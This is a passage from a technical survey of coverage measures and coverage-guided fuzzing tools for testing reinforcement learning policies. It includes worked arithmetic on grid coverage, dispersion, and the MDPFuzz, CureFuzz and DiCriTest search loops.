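where Ŝ_M is the set of abstract states that training visited and Ŝ_T the set that the tests visited. Only combinations that actually occurred enter the denominator, which removes the empty corners of a grid. In exchange, a perfect score shows only that the tests went everywhere that training did. DeepCruiser therefore has a separate measure for states a few steps outside the training set.

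A tester can also use the simulator's limits as the ranges. The denominator then stays the same for every policy, which makes comparisons easier, but it includes cells that the laws of motion rule out.

### The arithmetic of dimension

A grid becomes useless as the number of dimensions grows. Dividing each of the 15 numbers in a BipedalWalker test case into ten bins gives 10¹⁵ cells. Kang and colleagues ran 445,000 random test cases in twelve hours. Even if each had landed in a different cell, they would have covered only about one cell in two billion.

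Counting visited states doesn't help. At up to 300 steps per run, those test cases produce at most 134 million states. The policy reads a state of 24 numbers, which gives 10²⁴ cells, so the test cases can cover at most about one cell in 7.5 × 10¹⁵. Most of those cells describe positions that no robot could be in, and counting the rest isn't practical.

He and colleagues measured the coverage of their fuzzer, CureFuzz, with 5, 10 and 100 bins per dimension. In the multi-agent task Coop Navi, CureFuzz covered 0.059% of the cells with 5 bins, 0.00007% with 10, and a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁸ with 100. These figures fit a state of 12 numbers. If the state has that size, the number of filled cells rose from about 144,000 to 700,000 to a million, while the total number of cells grew from 244 million to 10²⁴.

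With 100 bins, almost every test case presumably falls in its own cell, so coverage is roughly the number of test cases divided by 10²⁴. CureFuzz's coverage was about twice MDPFuzz's. Some of that difference may come from speed, since He and colleagues timed CureFuzz's calculations in this task at 0.006 seconds and MDPFuzz's at 0.033. For one of the two CARLA policies, coverage shrank much more slowly, from 8.0% to 3.4% to 0.01%. The grid therefore seems to cover only about three numbers, although a CARLA scene contains the positions and angles of many vehicles. So the percentages for the two tasks aren't comparable.

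Counting small combinations of dimensions keeps the number of cells manageable. The table gives the arithmetic for 15 dimensions with ten bins each. The last column is the number of uniformly random test cases needed to bring the average number of empty cells below one.

| Dimensions taken together | Combinations | Cells | Random test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 150 | 48 |
| 2 | 105 | 10,500 | 920 |
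| 3 | 455 | 455,000 | 13,000 |
| 4 | 1,365 | 13.7 million | 164,000 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 300 million | 2 million |
| 15 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Pairs are easy to fill because each test case covers 105 of the 10,500 cells. Random testing would fill them in about a minute and a half at the speed of Kang and colleagues' BipedalWalker runs. After that, pairwise coverage is at or near 100%, so it cannot distinguish a good test case from a bad one. For a fuzzer that has twelve hours to run, triples or groups of four would be a more useful target.

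Covering every pair of conditions can also miss failures that need three at once. For example, a car might fail only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the vehicle ahead brakes. A set of tests can contain every pair of these conditions without containing all three. If each condition is one bin out of ten, a random test case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting all three, so the 920 random test cases that fill the pairs have a 40% chance of missing the failure. Covering groups of four would catch this failure but could miss one that needs five conditions, and any grid can miss an unsafe region smaller than a cell.

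This arithmetic applies most directly to test cases, whose values a tester can set. Visited states are harder to control. If a high speed and a sharp turn never occur together under the policy, the cell for that combination stays empty however long testing continues, possibly because the policy is good.

A tester who only wants to compare two sets of tests can count the states each set visits without dividing by the total number of states. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts the different states that test cases visit in four video games. In Space Invaders, its method of choosing test cases yielded 30.7 unique observations per test case, compared with 2.3 for the baseline. The gain was about 50% in Asterix and Seaquest, but the baseline was slightly ahead in Breakout. Such counts work best for discrete states. With continuous positions and speeds, nearly every state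 is unique, so the count roughly equals the number of time steps.

### Gaps and evenness

Distances between tests can replace cells. Dispersion is the size of the largest untested gap. For a set of tests P in a space X,

δ(P) = max over x in X of (min over p in P of ‖x − p‖)

Dispersion is the largest distance from any point in X to its nearest test. LaValle (2020), in *Dispersion definition*, describes it as the radius of the largest empty ball, with the ball cut off at the boundary of the space. If the tester measures distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the ball is a cube. Some mathematicians define dispersion by the volume of the largest gap instead of its radius, as in *Quasi Monte Carlo methods and the dispersion of point sequences*.

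Star discrepancy measures how far the tests depart from an even spread. Take a box B with one corner fixed at the lowest corner of the space. If the tests were perfectly even, a box with 30% of the volume would contain 30% of the tests. The star discrepancy D* is the largest mismatch over all such boxes:

D*(P) = max over B of | (share of tests in B) − (share of volume in B) |

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) subtracts this value from 1 to get a coverage figure. A cyber-physical system is a computer-controlled machine, such as a car or a power plant.

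Suppose that a test case has two numbers, both between 0 and 1, and that the budget allows four tests.

| Position of the four tests | Dispersion | Star discrepancy | Coverage, 1 − D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: (0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75) | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Staggered: (0.125, 0.625), (0.375, 0.125), (0.625, 0.875), (0.875, 0.375) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Clustered: (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

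The clustered tests do badly on both measures because the far corner of the square is 0.99 away from the nearest test. The grid has the smallest gap but a worse discrepancy than the staggered tests. The box from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0.75) contains all four grid points but only 56% of the area, a mismatch of 0.44. LaValle explains in *Relating dispersion and discrepancy* (2020) that grids generally have this problem because their rows line up with the edges of boxes. A low discrepancy guarantees a low dispersion, but not the other way round.

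Dispersion is more directly useful for finding failures. If the unsafe region contains a ball with a radius larger than the dispersion, at least one test must land in it. With the grid in the table, at least one test lands in any unsafe disc of radius 0.36. Discrepancy matters more for estimating averages, such as a failure rate, because each part of the space should contribute to the average in proportion to its size.

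Good coverage by either measure becomes harder to achieve as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a cube extends a distance δ in every direction around each test. For the dispersion to be δ, these cubes must together fill the space, so with N tests in 15 dimensions, each scaled to length 1, N · (2δ)¹⁵ must be at least 1. For 445,000 tests, δ is at least 0.21. However the tests are placed, some point differs from every test by at least 21% of the range in at least one dimension.

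Finding the largest gap means finding the point farthest from all existing tests. Lin and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard in many dimensions, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. It is simple in one dimension. With tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a line from 0 to 1, the farthest point is 1, at a distance of 0.3, followed by 0.5, at a distance of 0.2. Their method of spreading test cases therefore chooses each new test case one coordinate at a time. It starts with the dimension that has the widest gap, keeps only the earlier tests that lie close to the new value, and repeats the step for the next dimension.

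Star discrepancy also takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly, so testers divide the space into boxes and use the number of points in each to calculate an upper and a lower bound. According to *Coverage Explorer* (2023), researchers have used star discrepancy to make coverage-guided testing more efficient by identifying critical areas of a system. This kind of testing is meant to explore the whole state space, whereas falsification searches for paths that break a stated safety rule.

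A cheaper relative of dispersion takes an average over a grid of reference points instead of looking for the single worst place. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) gives the formula

C = 1 − (1/n) · Σⱼ min(dⱼ, g) / g

where n is the number of reference points, g is the spacing between them, and dⱼ is the distance from reference point j to the nearest recorded path. It applies this only to paths that ended in failure, but the formula works for any set of points. The average can hide a large gap. With nine reference points at a spacing of 0.5, the grid of four tests from the table scores 0.29 and the clustered tests score 0.25, although the largest gap is almost three times as wide in the clustered set. The cap at g treats every distant reference point alike, and the clustered tests earn credit for being very close to a few of the others.

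Lin and colleagues measure spread by entropy, a quantity that is higher when points are more dispersed. They estimate it from the distance between each test case and its tenth-nearest neighbour:

H = ψ(n) − ψ(k) + log V + (d/n) · Σᵢ log εᵢ

Here n is the number of test cases, d the number of dimensions, k the neighbour's rank (10), V the volume of a ball of radius 1, ψ a standard function that grows roughly like a logarithm, and εᵢ twice the distance from test case i to its neighbour. Unlike dispersion, this entropy estimate uses only distances between tests, so two well-spread groups with a large gap between them can still score highly. The values also depend heavily on dimension. Doubling all distances adds 1.4 to H in Lunar Lander, where d is 2, and 32.6 in the humanoid task, where d is 47, so Lin and colleagues compare entropies only within one environment.

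### Approximate Pseudo-Coverage

Kusari tried to avoid the explosion of cells by flattening the state space before counting. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the paper that introduced his measure, Approximate Pseudo-Coverage, with trials on Cart Pole, in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and on a simulated highway. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calculates it as follows:

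1. Collect a batch of visited states.
2. Use t-SNE, a standard method for drawing high-dimensional data, to give each state a position on a flat map, so that similar states end up close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map, with limits set by the outermost points.
4. Divide the number of occupied cells by the number of all cells.

A two-dimensional grid is easy to fill, however many dimensions the original state has. But coverage is the fraction of the map's cells that contain a point, and the size of the map depends on the data. Suppose that points occupy 60 of 100 cells, and that one new and very different state doubles the map's width. If the cells stay the same size, there are now 200, of which 61 contain a point. Finding the new state has therefore lowered coverage from 60% to about 31%.

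The map also loses the scale of the original states. t-SNE adjusts to how tightly packed the data are, so shrinking every state by the same factor doesn't change the similarities it computes between states. If one car strayed up to a metre from the centre of its lane and another strayed up to a centimetre in the same pattern, they would get equivalent maps and the same coverage, apart from randomness in how the maps are drawn, even though the first car explored a hundred times as much of the road.

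Each batch gets a new map, so the cells in one batch's map don't correspond to those in another's. The measure can show whether the states within one batch cluster or spread out, but it is a poor way to track how much of a fixed state space the tests have covered over time. A tester could fix this by choosing the two map coordinates in advance, for example as two weighted sums of the state variables. The percentages would then be comparable across batches, but states that differ only in ways the coordinates don't capture would fall into the same cell.

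### Coverage inside the network

The first attempts to apply coverage to learned policies borrowed neuron coverage from image classifiers. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues tracked it in two networks learning MountainCar. At each step they divided the number of active neurons by the total number. They also calculated a cumulative version, which counted every neuron that had been active at least once so far.

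Each network went through five rounds of 1,000 training episodes, with 20 test episodes for every training episode in which the car reached the goal. On average, 95% of neurons in Model A and 86% in Model B were active during training. But Model A succeeded in only 42% of test episodes, compared with 77% for Model B. Coverage also dropped in testing, by 45% for Model A and 30% for Model B. One likely reason for the drop is that random actions and changing weights during training produce activation patterns that the trained policy does not repeat.

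Trujillo and colleagues then correlated neuron coverage with total reward. The correlation was −0.06 for Model A, close to none, and −0.56 for Model B, where higher coverage went along with lower reward. They concluded that good neuron coverage doesn't necessarily mean success at the task. This evidence comes from only two networks and one small problem. It also concerns reward, while a tester would rather know whether tests that activate more neurons find more failures.

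Plain neuron coverage does not account for time, so a neuron in a cruise controller that is active for a single step counts the same as one active through ten seconds of braking. In 2021, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, proposed four criteria based on when a neuron is active, for how long, and how its output changes. They added these to a falsification search, which is normally guided only by how close the system's output comes to breaking the safety rule. In preliminary experiments on adaptive cruise control, the search found violations more often when it was also guided by coverage.

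FalsifAI, a later version of this work, has more criteria. Guo and colleagues describe instant neuron coverage as the share of neurons that are active at least once within a time window, and timed neuron coverage as the share that stay active continuously for a given duration. Other criteria count neurons whose output keeps rising or falling, or neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer. All of these criteria require access to the network's internal values, which a tester may not have.

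Neuron coverage for policies is now mostly of historical interest. Guo and colleagues list only two sets of measures designed specifically for reinforcement learning: Trujillo's neuron counts and the six state and action measures of Shi, Yin and Zheng. Recent fuzzers for policies, such as MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, instead score the novelty of visited states, without using the network's internals. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* summarises studies in which raising neuron coverage brought no clear benefit and may even have done harm. It uses a Markov decision process learned from the system's behaviour to help select test cases, and compares the neuron activation produced by different selection methods.

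Researchers have also continued to study coverage of the inside of networks outside control. In *Markov model based coverage testing of deep learning software systems*, Shi, Yin and Shi (2025) trace the chains of neurons that matter most for a decision, instead of counting single neurons, and model the steps from layer to layer as a Markov chain. They compare the transition probabilities for test inputs with those for training inputs, sort the differences into buckets, and report the share of buckets that the tests filled. This share rose with the number of faults that the tests detected.

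## How a coverage-guided search runs

A coverage-guided fuzzer repeatedly takes a stored test case, alters it, runs the policy on the new case and decides whether to store it. Coverage can affect which case it takes, how it alters that case and which new cases it stores. Most later fuzzers for learned policies keep MDPFuzz's loop and replace one or two parts of it.

### The loop in MDPFuzz

MDPFuzz doesn't need the network's weights, the transition function or the formula for the reward. It only has to set the starting state, record the states that follow and receive the total reward at the end. Pang and colleagues give the procedure as follows:

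1. Draw N starting states at random from the permitted range. These are the first seeds in the pool.
2. Run the policy from each seed and from a slightly perturbed copy. Store the seed's total reward, its outcome sensitivity (the gap between the two rewards divided by the size of the perturbation) and the density of its path. The density is a number that should be low when the path is unlike earlier ones.
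3. Pick a seed with probability proportional to its sensitivity. Seed k, with sensitivity Eₖ, has probability Eₖ / ΣEᵢ.
4. Add small random noise to the seed, and check that the result is a valid start from which a good policy could succeed.
5. Run the policy from the altered start, and compute the total reward and the density of the new path.
6. If the oracle marks the run as a failure, add the test case to the list of failures. If the run passes, add the case to the pool when its total reward is lower than its parent's or its density is below a threshold τ. Measure the sensitivity of any case that joins the pool.
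7. Go back to step 3 until the time runs out.

A lower reward suggests that the search is moving towards danger, and a low density suggests that it has found new behaviour. MDPFuzz adds a case to the pool if it has either one. After that, only the case's sensitivity affects how often MDPFuzz picks it.

### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the pool holds seeds A, B and C, with sensitivities 8, 1 and 1 and total rewards 50, 80 and 90. The threshold τ is 0.01. MDPFuzz picks A with probability 80%, and B and C with probability 10% each.

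In round one, the search picks A and alters it to produce A₂, which earns a reward of 42 and has a density of 0.3. The path is not new, but the reward has fallen from 50 to 42, so A₂ joins the pool. Another run, from a perturbed copy of A₂, gives A₂ a sensitivity of 5. The sensitivities now add up to 15, and the chances of being picked next are 53% for A, 33% for A₂ and 7% each for B and C.

In round two MDPFuzz happens to pick C. The altered case, C₂, earns 93, more than C's 90, but its density of 0.008 is below the threshold, so it joins the pool as a rare path with a sensitivity of 1. MDPFuzz also updates its record of known paths. In an illustration by Pang and colleagues, such an update raises the new path's density from 0.008 to 0.048, and similar paths found later no longer count as rare.

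In round three, MDPFuzz picks A₂, which now has a 31% chance of being drawn. The policy fails from the altered start. MDPFuzz adds the case to the list of failures and leaves the pool unchanged, so A₂ is just as likely to be drawn in round four. Together, A and A₂ get 81% of the draws. This is a good use of time if A lies near the edge of an unsafe region, but if A's sensitivity of 8 came from one unlucky perturbation, the search wastes about four runs out of five.

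### What the original experiments found

Pang and colleagues tested five policies. For each, they sampled seeds for two hours and then ran the loop for twelve, and they averaged the results of three such campaigns.

| Policy under test | Altered cases run | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, trained by reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 4.7% |
| CARLA, trained by copying an expert | 3,167 | 88 | 2.8% |
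| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 | 0.02% |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 1.9% |

MDPFuzz found at least 80 failures for every policy, but these are counts of test cases, so 80 failures could be small variations on one fault. The Coop Navi figure is also doubtful. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the released code for this task stored references to the starting states instead of copies, so the seeds turned into the final states of earlier runs. If the published experiment used the same code, MDPFuzz often altered states in which the episode was already over.

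To find out whether density helps, Pang and colleagues also ran a reduced version that keeps a case only when the reward falls. It found fewer failures than the full version for all five policies. In ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of failures for the first four hours. In the remaining eight hours, the reduced version found hardly any, while the full version found another 37. In their replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb reached the opposite conclusion in most cases.

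Pang and colleagues also plotted the distributions of visited states for the CARLA policy and found that the full version covered a wider area. This is weaker evidence than the failure counts, because the plots show the same density estimate that the full version used to choose which cases to keep. Since it favored cases with low density, it should cover a wider area on these plots.

### Measuring how rare a path is

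Checking whether a path is new by comparing it with every earlier path gets slower as paths accumulate. Pang and colleagues timed this for CARLA paths of 100 steps, with 17 numbers per state. Checking one new path took 5 seconds against 100 stored paths, 54 seconds against 1,000 and 157 seconds against 3,000. MDPFuzz's density estimate takes 0.25 seconds regardless of how many paths came before.

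The density of a path of M states is

p(s₀) · ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ),  for t = 0 to M − 2

Here p(sₜ) is the density of a single state and p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the density of a state and its successor. Dividing p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) by p(sₜ) gives the density of the next state given the current one. Because of the Markov property, the next state depends only on the current one, so multiplying these ratios gives the density of the whole path. MDPFuzz therefore only has to estimate densities for single states and pairs of neighbouring states, which is much easier than estimating them for sequences of 100 states.

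It estimates the two densities with Gaussian mixture models. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped hill, and a mixture adds several hills together:

p(s) = φ₁N₁(s) + φ₂N₂(s) + … + φ_K N_K(s)

Each N is a Gaussian with its own centre, width and orientation, and the weights φ add up to 1. For example, if a car spends 70% of its time around position −0.5 and 30% around −1.0, two Gaussians describe this well. The one centred at −0.5 has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the one centred at −1.0 has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The density is about 2.8 at −0.5 and practically zero at 0.3, so a visit to 0.3 would count as new. A density can exceed 1 where a Gaussian is narrow because it is probability per unit of length.

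MDPFuzz uses ten hills for single states and ten for pairs. With 17 numbers per state and unrestricted hill shapes, the two models together have about 8,000 parameters to fit. Fitting a mixture normally takes repeated passes over all the data. Each pass assigns every point to the hills in proportion to how well they fit it, then moves and reshapes the hills accordingly. MDPFuzz instead uses an incremental version called DynEM, which shifts the hills slightly towards each new path without revisiting old ones. It updates the hills only for paths whose density is below τ, so a path that the policy takes in most runs doesn't keep adding weight to its region.

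### Why the threshold hardly matters

Multiplying hundreds of ratios gives extremely small or large products. A ratio of 0.8 at each of 200 steps gives about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and a ratio of 1.2 gives about 7 × 10¹⁵. Pang and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.01, but any value between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10¹⁵ would classify each of these two paths as 0.01 does.

Over 200 steps, applying a threshold of 0.01 is equivalent to checking whether the geometric mean of the ratios is below 0.977, ignoring the factor for the first state. Making the threshold ten times as high raises this cutoff to 0.989. The result depends on whether the ratios tend to fall above or below 1, which is determined by things unrelated to novelty.

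The ratios depend on the choice of units. If a state is a single position and the tester switches from metres to centimetres, every ratio becomes 100 times smaller. A path with ratios of 1.2 now has ratios of 0.012, so it looks extremely rare instead of extremely common. If each state has 17 numbers and all are converted this way, each ratio shrinks by a factor of 10³⁴.

The product also depends on the length of the run. With a ratio of 0.99 per step, it is about 0.05 after 300 steps and 0.007 after 500. The same kind of behaviour is therefore common in a short run and rare in a long one.

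The ratio partly measures how coarse the mixture model's fit is. MDPFuzz targets deterministic policies, and in a deterministic environment the current state fixes the next one exactly, so the true density of the next state is infinite at one point and zero everywhere else. The mixture model returns a finite number only because its components have some width.

Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the released code, unlike the published formula, replaces any ratio above 1 with 1, apparently so that the densities behave like probabilities. This prevents huge products but makes small ones more likely. If the ratios alternate between 0.8 and 1.25 over 200 steps, the published formula gives a product of 1, while the capped version gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which makes an ordinary path look rare.

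The code also updates the single-state model with only the first state of each path, and the pair model with a tenth of the states. Pang and colleagues told Mazouni and Gotlieb that this was a reasonable trade-off between speed and accuracy. But a model trained only on starting states will presumably assign a tiny density to states in the middle of a run. Dividing by that density could make the ratio very large, and the cap would then reduce it to 1. The net result of these two effects is hard to predict and probably differs from task to task.

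A better rule would average the logarithms of the ratios, which removes most of the effect of path length, and keep, say, the 5% of paths with the lowest average so far. Ranking paths against each other also cancels the units.

### CureFuzz: novelty as prediction error

CureFuzz replaces the mixture models with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns any state into an arbitrary list of numbers. The other is trained during the search to reproduce those numbers. The novelty of a state is the squared difference between the two outputs, and the novelty of a path is the average over its states.

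The numbers have no meaning, but they give the trained network something to learn. The network's error falls in regions that the search visits often, because it trains on them more, and stays higher in unfamiliar regions. CureFuzz averages over the states in a path instead of multiplying, so a path's novelty doesn't automatically grow or shrink with its length.

CureFuzz also changes how the search picks seeds. Each seed gets a score, usually called its energy,

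E = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

where r is the total reward and i the novelty. The last quantity, d, is the distance between the final states of two runs, one from the seed and one from a slightly perturbed copy. It is thus a form of path sensitivity, where MDPFuzz uses outcome sensitivity. The factors α, β and γ set the importance of each term. The rule for joining the pool is similar to MDPFuzz's: the reward has to fall below the parent's, or the novelty has to exceed a threshold.

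He and colleagues timed each fuzzer's calculations, excluding the simulation itself. For the first CARLA policy, these calculations took 0.008 seconds per test in CureFuzz and 0.855 in MDPFuzz, and for BipedalWalker they took 0.011 and 0.970 seconds. Kang and colleagues, however, found that a later version of MDPFuzz completed about four times as many BipedalWalker tests in twelve hours as CureFuzz did. They attribute CureFuzz's slowness to the training of its network. The relative speed of the two fuzzers therefore seems to depend on the implementation as much as on the method.

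The same design was still in use in August 2026. *Learning from the Test* (2026) presents Delta, a fuzzer that picks seeds in proportion to their energy and scores their diversity with a curiosity module. Delta also runs a second policy, the challenger, from each altered start and compares its behaviour with that of the policy under test.

### SeqDivFuzz: stopping runs that repeat earlier ones

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz evaluate a path after the run has ended, so they simulate the full run even when its path is nearly identical to an earlier one. SeqDivFuzz checks the path during the run and stops the run early if the path resembles earlier ones.

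SeqDivFuzz, described by Kang and colleagues, checks a run against a stored sample of reference paths, called golden sequences. A Siamese network, which is one network applied to two inputs so that their outputs can be compared, estimates how similar the current sequence of states is to the references. A vote among several comparisons then determines whether the run continues or the search moves on to another seed.

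Early stopping can save time only if a run takes longer than the check. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, an unguided BipedalWalker run took about 0.1 seconds, so stopping one early could save no more than that, while SeqDivFuzz took 5.8 seconds per test. In CARLA, an unguided run took 18 seconds, so early stopping could save much more time, but SeqDivFuzz still averaged 21 seconds.

The method also assumes that runs which start alike end alike. Two cars may follow the same street for eight seconds before the second crashes at a junction. If the search stops the second run after five seconds because it resembles the first, it misses the collision. This mistake is more likely when the policy has high path sensitivity.

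### Quality-diversity search: one case for each type of behaviour

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) observe that a long list of similar failures teaches an engineer little. They therefore adapt quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods that roboticists use to find many different ways of doing a task. They keep the policy fixed and vary the starting state, whereas in robotics the method varies the policy.

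The tester first chooses a few numbers that describe behaviour. For a spacecraft landing, these might be its touchdown position and speed. In the version called MAP-Elites, a grid divides the range of these numbers into cells, each of which holds at most one test case. The search picks a stored case, alters it, runs the policy on it and finds the cell that matches the resulting behaviour. It stores the new case if that cell is empty. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two cases has the lower total reward.

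Suppose the cell for "far left, fast" holds a case with a reward of 120. A new case with the same behaviour replaces it if its reward is 90, but not if it is 150. At the end, the tester collects the cases that the oracle marked as failures. A low-reward run isn't always a failure, so one that wastes fuel but lands safely could replace a failure in its cell. A tester who wants every failure should save them in a separate list.

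Mazouni and colleagues also try Novelty Search, which searches only for new behaviour and does not use reward. They try it because the oracle returns only pass or fail, which does not show how close a passing run came to failing. Both versions treat the policy and the simulator as black boxes and assume fixed random seeds, so that each test case has a single behaviour.

The descriptors determine what the search can find. If touchdown position and speed define the grid, a craft that nearly tips over and then lands normally shares a cell with one that descends smoothly.

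### Wan and colleagues: altering seeds by gradient

The fuzzers described so far alter seeds blindly. *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRLFuzz, which uses the network to choose the direction of each change. Lin and colleagues classify it as a white-box method because it needs the gradient of the policy's Q-network. A Q-network estimates, for each possible action, the total reward that will follow. Its gradient shows which small change to the state would lower that estimate fastest.

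The tester doesn't have to differentiate the simulator, because the Q-network already forecasts the whole run. One gradient takes about as much computation as a few queries to the network, far less than a CARLA episode takes.

The forecast's accuracy depends on the training, though. A policy may fail from an unfamiliar start because its Q-network overestimates how well it will do there, and the gradient would then lead the search away from the failure. Coverage guidance may help by sending the search to starts that are forecast to be safe. Wan and colleagues measure the diversity of the failures they find by the average distance between pairs of failing cases. The method doesn't apply to policies without a Q-network, such as those trained by copying an expert.

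### Coverage Explorer: choosing the destination first

Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapted the fuzzing loop to machines with continuous states and inputs that vary over time. Their tool, CPSFuzz, uses a coverage score to pick promising inputs to alter. *Coverage Explorer*, a later tool from some of the same researchers, instead starts by picking states that no test has reached and then searches for a way to reach them.

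Each visited state counts as covering the area around it, with less coverage farther away. Coverage Explorer draws random states from the whole space and rejects those in areas already well covered. It groups the rest into clusters so that one test can aim at several nearby targets. To plan the route, it fits a Koopman model to recorded runs. Such a model adds quantities to the state, for instance squares and products of the original values, so that a linear formula can predict the next step reasonably well. Model predictive control, a standard planning method, then uses the formula to choose inputs that steer the system towards the target.

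The tool measures coverage over system states, and the tester doesn't need access to the network's weights. However, each test takes a lot of computation to prepare, because the tool has to maintain the model and solve a planning problem. That work is wasted if a random target turns out to be unreachable. The experiments measure the tool's coverage, so they don't show how many additional failures it would find.

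### DiCriTest: switching between digging and exploring

MDPFuzz applies the same rules throughout a run. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses what to do next based on the failure rate over a recent window of tests. It also divides the space of test cases into a grid and records how many tests each cell has had and what share of them failed.

While this rate stays above a threshold, DiCriTest works much like MDPFuzz, picking stored cases with high sensitivity and perturbing them. When the rate drops below the threshold, it treats the neighbourhood as used up and moves to untested cells. With some probability it chooses an untested cell next to one with a high share of failures, and otherwise it chooses any untested cell. It stores a passing case when the case's score is worse than its parent's or when MDPFuzz's density formula rates its path as rare. Unlike MDPFuzz,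 it adjusts the density threshold based on earlier results, which may reduce the numerical problem described above.

The thresholds differ a lot between tasks. DiCriTest starts exploring when fewer than 0.1% of the last 1,000 tests failed for ACAS Xu, and when fewer than 14% of the last 100 failed for BipedalWalker. A tester with a new policy would need a rough idea of the policy's failure rate before choosing a threshold.

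Searching neighbouring cells is most useful when there are few dimensions. A cell has eight neighbours in two dimensions but 3¹⁵ − 1, or about 14 million, in 15 dimensions, so focusing on the neighbours of a dangerous cell barely narrows the search. With that many dimensions, almost every tested cell will also have been tested only once, so its recorded failure rate will be either 0% or 100%. Chu and colleagues report that DiCriTest found 56% more failures on average than the fuzzers they compared it with. They gave each method the same number of tests, so the comparison leaves out the time spent choosing them.

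### Spaces, access and cost

Each time in the table is twelve hours divided by the number of tests the method completed in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Without guidance, a test took 0.10 seconds in BipedalWalker and 18.2 seconds in CARLA. The MDPFuzz figures are for the updated version.

| Method | Space covered | What it needs from the policy | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | Visited states and pairs of successive states | Nothing internal | 0.12 s in BipedalWalker, 22.6 s in CARLA |
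| CureFuzz | Visited states | Nothing internal | 0.49 s, 19.5 s |
| SeqDivFuzz | Sequences of states | Nothing internal | 5.8 s, 20.9 s |
| Quality-diversity search | Types of behaviour that the tester defines | Nothing internal | 0.33 s, 19.9 s |
| DRLFuzz | Test cases, judging by its diversity measure | The Q-network and its gradient | One run plus gradients |
| Coverage Explorer | System states | Nothing internal | One run plus modelling and planning |
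| DiCriTest | Cells of test cases, and paths | Nothing internal | One run plus grid records and MDPFuzz's density |

In CARLA, all four measured methods require between 7% and 25% more computation than an unguided run. In BipedalWalker, the range is from about 20% more to 60 times as much.

### How large a step to take

He et al. call the size of the perturbation a critical factor, and they reused MDPFuzz's code for altering seeds so that perturbation size would not distort their comparison. To see why size matters so much, suppose the test case is a single number between 0 and 1, and the unsafe region is an interval 0.01 wide that begins 0.02 away from the seed.

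| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that one altered case fails |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 50 |
| Uniform random draw, ignoring the seed | 1 in 100 |

Steps of 0.005 are almost useless on their own, but they can succeed if the reward falls steadily on the way to the strip, because the search keeps each small improvement and continues from there. If the reward stays flat until failure, the search succeeds only when a large step happens to land in the strip. As the steps get larger, the search becomes more like random testing.

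When an input has many dimensions, small changes to each one add up, so to stay close to a promising seed, a tester may have to alter only a few of the numbers each time. Changing too little is also wasteful. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that about 20% of the altered terrains in MDPFuzz's BipedalWalker code were identical to the original.

### When to drop a seed

The published MDPFuzz algorithm never removes anything from the pool. If the total reward varies smoothly, about half of all small changes will lower it, so about half of the passing cases will join the pool for that reason alone. At the speed that Kang and colleagues measured in BipedalWalker, a pool of 1,000 seeds would grow to about 180,000 in twelve hours. The search would then draw the average seed about twice in the whole campaign.

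MDPFuzz draws seeds in proportion to their sensitivity, but it makes only one rough estimate of each seed's sensitivity, from a single perturbation. Suppose 999 seeds have a sensitivity of 1, and another gets 1,000 because its one perturbation happened to cross into the unsafe region. That seed receives about half of all the draws. Its share doesn't fall even if the next thousand alterations find nothing new, and it shrinks only slowly as the pool grows.

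Testers could cap the sensitivities, lower a seed's share each time they draw it, or drop it after a set number of fruitless attempts. Quality-diversity search avoids the problem because the number of cells limits the size of the archive. Pang and colleagues may also have pruned seeds. They report that the reduced version of MDPFuzz ran out of seeds in ACAS Xu, which could not happen under the published algorithm.

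### Danger against novelty

A search that only follows falling rewards tends to find the nearest unsafe region and stay there. He et al. reran MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu and got an average of 183 failures. When they divided each dimension into 100 bins, those failures occupied only nine of the resulting cells, even though MDPFuzz's density rule is meant to encourage variety. CureFuzz's 268 failures occupied 17 cells.

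A search that only follows novelty can spend its whole budget on unusual but harmless runs. A single constant often sets the balance between novelty and low reward. In CureFuzz's formula, this constant is α. If one seed has a total reward of 300 and another has −100, an α of 0.01 gives reward terms of 0.05 and 2.7, so the other terms still have some influence. With an α of 0.1, the second seed's term is about 22,000, and the search will pick that seed on nearly every draw, however familiar its path is. Since rewards have a different scale in each task, a value of α that works for a walking robot may be useless for a car.

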